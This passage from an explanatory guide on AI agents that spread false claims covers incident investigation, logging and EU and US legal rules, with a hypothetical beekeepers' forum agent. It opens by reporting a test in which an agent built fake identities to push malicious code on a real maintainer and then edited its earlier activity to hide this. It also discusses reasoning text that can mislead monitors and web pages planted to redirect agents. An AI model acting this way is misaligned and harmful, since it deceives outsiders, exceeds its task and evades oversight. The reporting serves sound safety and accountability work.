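In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. No one was monitoring what the agent wrote, and AISI's security team noticed only because data was leaving a test machine through the Tor anonymity network.

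To the maintainer, this would have looked like a small, ordinary influence operation, with several invented people supporting one another. But AISI had the instructions and transcripts, which showed that the operator had asked only for the protected data and that no outsider had redirected the agent. AISI concluded that the agent "was never instructed to deceive" and had deceived in pursuit of its task.

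The set-up contributed to the agent's behaviour, because in some runs the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Anthropic said this made the task very hard or even impossible to complete within the rules, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

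The cause may also have been an honest mistake, since Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by going back to the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They took the summary of its work so far, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

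A mistaken belief doesn't seem to have caused the attack, because correcting it didn't stop the attack. After about four corrections were added, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even after 16, it continued the attack in every sample. An added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The model's bad arguments all supported the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it often inferred from a file for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers suspect that training gave too much reward for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect.

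Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes the incident only partly to the test's design. The company called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and, as Constantin reports, "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this incident and the company's earlier ones to poor operational security and to two faults in the model, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic's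 account is fairly persuasive because the company had an interest in blaming AISI's configuration and AISI had an interest in blaming the model, yet each accepted part of the responsibility.

They agree less about why the newer Claude models attacked far less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. AISI says it can't separate the two. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of the simulated runs, and the later models did so much more often. An operator who wants to know how a newer model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test will have to look at logs of its ordinary use.

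### Records an operator needs

AISI could test a cause because it had kept what the model received. The beekeepers' association can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose its agent has accused the breeder, and the secretary can restore the exact input from just before the post. The secretary runs the agent from that point 50 times on a replica forum, then repeats this with one item removed each time. With invented numbers:

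| What the agent receives | Runs that produce the accusation |
|---|---|
| The original input | 34 of 50 |
| The same without a buying guide from the web | 3 of 50 |
| The same without the memory notes | 33 of 50 |
| The same without the instruction to liven up the forum | 12 of 50 |

The agent would rarely have made the accusation without the buying guide, and the memory had no effect. The secretary's instruction made the agent much more likely to repeat what it had read. So whoever wrote the guide and the secretary both contributed, although perhaps only the guide's writer wanted the accusation made. The secretary needs to run each version many times, because a single run without the accusation would prove little.

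None of this is possible without the right records:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Every version of the standing instructions and skills, with who changed them and when | Did the operator ask for this, or did someone alter the files? |
| What started each cycle, such as a timer or a message | Did a person step in just before the post? |
| Every message to the agent, with the sender's permanent account ID | Did a user or an impostor ask for it? |
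| The exact text of each page and post, as the agent received it | Did an outsider plant something that has since disappeared? |
| Each memory note, its original source and any later change | Did the claim come from an earlier session? |
| The model's name, version and settings for each call | Did an update change its behaviour, and can anyone repeat the run? |
| The model's full output, with its reasoning where the developer provides it | At which step did the accusation first appear? |
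| Each tool request, the gateway's response and the name of anyone who approved it | How did the post get out? |
| Each published post, with its address and any later edits | What did readers see, and who needs a correction? |

In the MJ Rathbun case, there was no public copy of the third record and no reliable history for the first. Most operators who log anything keep the posts and tool requests, which show what the agent did but not why.

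Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the incident without the model's reasoning text, but had no way to verify it. Reasoning text can also mislead a monitor. They note that in an earlier incident, Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning contained a justification for what it was doing. An investigator should therefore compare the reasoning with the model's actions and input, and rely on the actions and input where the reasoning conflicts with them.

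The agent must not be able to change the log. Mythos 5 edited its public activity when challenged, and the agent Ash deleted its own memory files on an impostor's orders. A separate program, such as the gateway, should write the records to storage that the agent has no password for.

Even a small operator can afford to store the log. If the beekeepers' agent reads 500 items a day at 20 kilobytes each, a year's items take up less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a better reason to limit logging, since the log will contain members' messages and perhaps their addresses. The association can restrict access to two committee members and delete entries once they are no longer needed. If the agent keeps a memory note for six months, the association has to keep the record of the note's source for at least that long.

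## Checking the laws and developers' rules that apply

Once the beekeepers' association knows why its agent accused the breeder, someone may be held responsible for the accusation. Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly written their rules for people who intend to deceive and for firms that supply AI. An honest operator whose agent was hijacked fits neither group, and the rules treat such operators inconsistently. The rules also vary by place, so the discussion below places the association in Ireland for European law and in California for American law.

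### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The association is a deployer, and it may also be a provider if it assembled the agent itself. One example of a provider in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) is an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use. Such guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

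Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned providers and deployers from using some subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can fall on someone other than the person deceived, so the breeder's loss could count if members cancel their orders because of a false story and the breeder's business closes.

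The ban doesn't require intent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply it even to systems that deceive people "without any human intending them to do so". That seems to include a redirected agent, but two other passages in the guidelines narrow the ban:

- False output that is merely incidental may fall outside it if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.
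- Harm doesn't count if it comes from outside factors that the provider or deployer could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

The guidelines' example of the second point is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their own life. A planted web page is also an outside factor, but researchers have published such attacks since 2023, so an operator can hardly call one unforeseeable. An association would have a decent argument under either passage if it had tested its agent and limited what the agent could publish, but a poor one if it had done nothing.

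A single forum post is unlikely to lead to a case. The Commission wants the ban interpreted narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* finds the threshold high and some of the conditions "highly subjective".

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented and child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on December 2, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Neither covers false accusations, but both treat intent differently from the manipulation ban. They exclude accidental generation, so a deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The manipulation ban has no such exclusion, so an accident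 can in principle breach it.

The personal-use exemption leaves another gap. If a hobbyist in the EU ran an agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh, purely as a personal experiment, the Act's duties on deployers might not apply, though national laws on defamation and harassment still would.

### What an agent has to disclose

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which covers transparency, has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with its duty to mark AI output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives one later date, February 2, 2027, for making watermark detection work across different companies' systems.

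Three of the duties matter for an agent that writes in public:

| Who must act | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the agent to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and for whom it is acting | The AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| Provider | Mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated | The AI only helps with standard editing |
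| Deployer | Visibly label published text that informs the public on matters of public interest | A person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

The European Commission specifically includes social media bots in the first duty, but excludes exchanges between agents when the output isn't meant to reach people.

The third duty probably covers the forum agent's posts about bee disease. Environmental protection and consumer safety are matters of public interest, even locally, and an open forum, unlike a small private chat group, has the large, unconnected readership that counts as publication. The review exception applies only if the reviewer has relevant knowledge and at least checks the facts. If a secretary approves forty replies a day without opening the sources, those replies would still need the label.

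Marking text is harder than labelling it. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to build patterns into Claude's wording that anyone with a secret key can detect. The technology blogger John Gruber called this "a perversion of writing", and critics fear that it will make prose worse and flag human text as AI-written. The same update cites an investigation by the publication Indicator, which found that only some companies had released the public detection tools they are now required to provide.

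Article 50 applies no matter who caused the content, but it concerns only where the text came from. If an outsider gets the beekeepers' agent to post a falsehood, the association still meets its transparency duties as long as the post carries the right label and the association's name. Having an agent pose as a retired beekeeper breaches those duties, even if everything else it writes is true. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, though authorities can take a small organisation's size into account.

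### Duties on model makers and large platforms

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the AI Act. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four "specified systemic risks", alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the code must always assess all four.

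The code defines the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which would not cover the manipulation of a few hundred beekeepers. Its list of things that can create systemic risk is more relevant to agents. The list includes access to tools, the level of human oversight, how easily someone can remove a model's guardrails, and interactions with other AI systems. A company that tested persuasion only in a chat window would ignore several of these. The code places no duties on people who run agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

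The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the online services where agents post. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from fake accounts and automated use of their services, and must pay for independent audits. A network of a thousand agent-run accounts is a systemic risk whether its operator set it up to deceive or an outsider hijacked it. A single false post usually isn't, but the platform must still deal with it if someone reports it as illegal.

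The DSA also has a labelling measure for realistic fake images, audio and video, however they were made, but it doesn't cover plain text. Another provision forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive users. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue tick misled people about which accounts X had verified. This matters for agents because an operator can buy the same tick for an invented person.

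AI products can come under the DSA. EU DisinfoLab reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. The AI Act makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point for checking AI built into such a service. A platform that only hosts other people's AI-written posts is not the deployer of the AI that wrote them.

### Bot laws in American states

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the person using the bot intends to deceive people about the content of the communication in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Someone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable. The law covers only bots on platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, so it could apply to the association's social media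 account but not to its forum. It places no duty on the platforms.

The intent requirement excludes redirected agents almost entirely. It also excludes some deliberate manipulation, such as a secretary damaging a breeder's reputation out of spite, because the secretary is neither selling anything nor seeking votes.

Maine's 2025 law bars a business from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless the business tells them otherwise. The law applies even if the business didn't intend to mislead anyone. Utah has a narrower rule, under which a business generally has to disclose its AI when a consumer clearly asks. Both laws target AI passing as human, so an agent that openly identifies itself as AI complies with them even if it repeats a planted lie.

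California's newer AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires large AI providers to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate and to offer a way to detect them. It doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to a written accusation.

### Who is liable for a false accusation

The breeder cannot recover money for lost customers under any bot law and would normally sue for defamation instead. In the United States, a defamation claim requires some fault by the defendant. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, and a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

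A model can't be sued, so a court has to decide what the people responsible for it knew and did, not what the model believed. If the secretary invented the inspection and told the agent to publicise it, the secretary knew the story was false, and using software to write the post is no defence. If a rival breeder planted the story, nobody at the association knew about it, so the case depends on negligence.

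Under a well-known American test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, someone is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking posts that name businesses would cut the yearly chance of a false accusation from 40% to 4%, and that an accusation would cost a breeder $20,000. The block would prevent an expected loss of 0.36 × $20,000, or $7,200 a year. If a volunteer could set it up in one weekend, the association would struggle to explain why it hadn't done so. Courts seldom do this arithmetic, but they do ask whether a known danger could have been prevented with little money or effort.

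Decided cases are few, and none involves a hijacked agent:

- **Walters v. OpenAI.** ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, which was untrue. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon found that the claim was false, and Walters had shown neither fault nor damage.
- **Moffatt v. Air Canada.** The airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation in 2024 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.
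- **Campact v. xAI.** In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement.

The Hamburg case is closest to the beekeepers' because an automated account had published the claim. *Walters* would help the association less than it might hope, because one sceptical journalist saw the answer in that case on a private screen, whereas hundreds of members could read the agent's post under a name they trust. In another suit, filed in 2025, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric alleges a kind of damage that Walters couldn't show. It says it lost customers because Google's AI summaries falsely reported legal action against it.

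Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects providers and users of online services from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. It would normally protect a social media company that hosts the agent's post. It would also protect the association from claims over what members write on its forum.

Section 230 is much less certain to protect the association for its own agent's posts. It covers "users" as well as companies, so it might protect the association if the agent only copied the rival's page word for word. But anyone who helps to create or develop the content loses the protection, and an agent that turns a web page into a new warning has arguably done that. By the end of 2025, no appeal court had settled whether this exception applies to AI-written text. In the EU, the DSA protects hosts that don't know about illegal content, or that remove it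 promptly once they do, but it doesn't protect them for content they publish themselves.

The association might try to pass the cost on to the AI company. The European Commission mentions the EU's new product liability directive among the laws that could apply. The directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from December 9, 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a ruined reputation. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

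### What developers forbid and what they test for

AI companies can address manipulation in their usage policies, which set out what customers may not do, and in their safety frameworks, which commit the company to testing models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. The three leading companies differ on whether to include manipulation in their safety frameworks.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model would need extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and doing so would likely cause severe harm on a large scale. The company said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. This approach is useful because someone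 has to measure how well a model can manipulate people, but a model could be good enough at it to ruin one person and still be far below the threshold.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version of the framework, in 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and the company had rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" risk for it. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its ban on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and its investigations of influence operations. Critics objected that this meant manipulation would be found after models were released. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and the media, told Fortune that OpenAI was ignoring the danger to children, people who know little about AI, and people living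 under authoritarian governments.

OpenAI's choice is easier to defend for mass campaigns than for other uses. Known campaigns have mostly failed for lack of an audience, which an investigation might reveal but a test of persuasiveness wouldn't. This defense doesn't apply to open-weight models, which OpenAI began releasing again in August 2025, because the company can't investigate their use. The experiments with debaters also showed that persuasion has become easy to measure. OpenAI has to assess harmful manipulation anyway, because it signed the EU's code a few months after dropping the category.

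Anthropic also left persuasion out of the thresholds in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, saying the ability was not yet well enough understood. It relies mainly on its usage policy, which forbids misinformation, impersonation and election interference, and requires agents that deal with the public to disclose that they are AI. Until September 2025 the policy also banned all campaign and lobbying content. Anthropic then narrowed this ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters, saying it wanted to allow legitimate political debate and research. The narrower ban is fairer to honest campaigners but harder to enforce, because reviewers can tell whether a tweet is political more easily than whether it is dishonest.

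Usage policies bind a developer's customers, and the rival breeder may not be one. OpenAI's policies, rewritten in October 2025, also forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive people, but someone who only publishes a web page hasn't agreed to those policies.

### Two versions of the forum agent

Suppose the same accusation spreads in two different cases. In the first, to sell a friend's queens, the secretary invents the accusation and builds an agent that poses as a retired beekeeper to spread it. In the second, the association's labelled agent repeats the accusation from a page that a rival breeder planted.

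| Rule | Agent built to deceive | Agent redirected by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Applies if the harm is significant | Unclear, and depends largely on precautions |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Breached, because the agent hides that it is AI | Met, although the story is false |
| DSA | A large platform must act against networks of such accounts | A platform need only respond to reports of the post |
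| California's bot law | Applies on a large platform, since the aim is a sale | Doesn't apply, because nobody using the agent meant to mislead |
| US defamation law | The secretary is liable, and probably the association | The association is liable if it was negligent |
| Developer's usage policy | Breached, and the company can close the account | The association intended no breach, but may still lose its account |

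On paper, the rules deal fairly well with the first agent. In the second case, the AI Act, the bot laws and the usage policies mostly don't apply to the rival breeder who wanted the accusation, because the breeder didn't supply the agent, had no authority over it and held no account with the AI company. Under ordinary law, the breeder is still responsible for the false page and, under the usual American rule, for repetition that could reasonably be expected. Repetition is very easy to expect when a page is written for AI assistants to find. But the victim first has to find out who wrote the page, and by then it may be gone.

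That leaves the association as the easiest defendant to find, even though it didn't want to publish a lie. Its best protection under both Article 5 and negligence law is evidence that it took the risk seriously, so it should keep its test results, the gateway's settings and the agent's logs. It should also correct the post as soon as the victim complains, because from then on it can no longer say that it didn't know the story was false.
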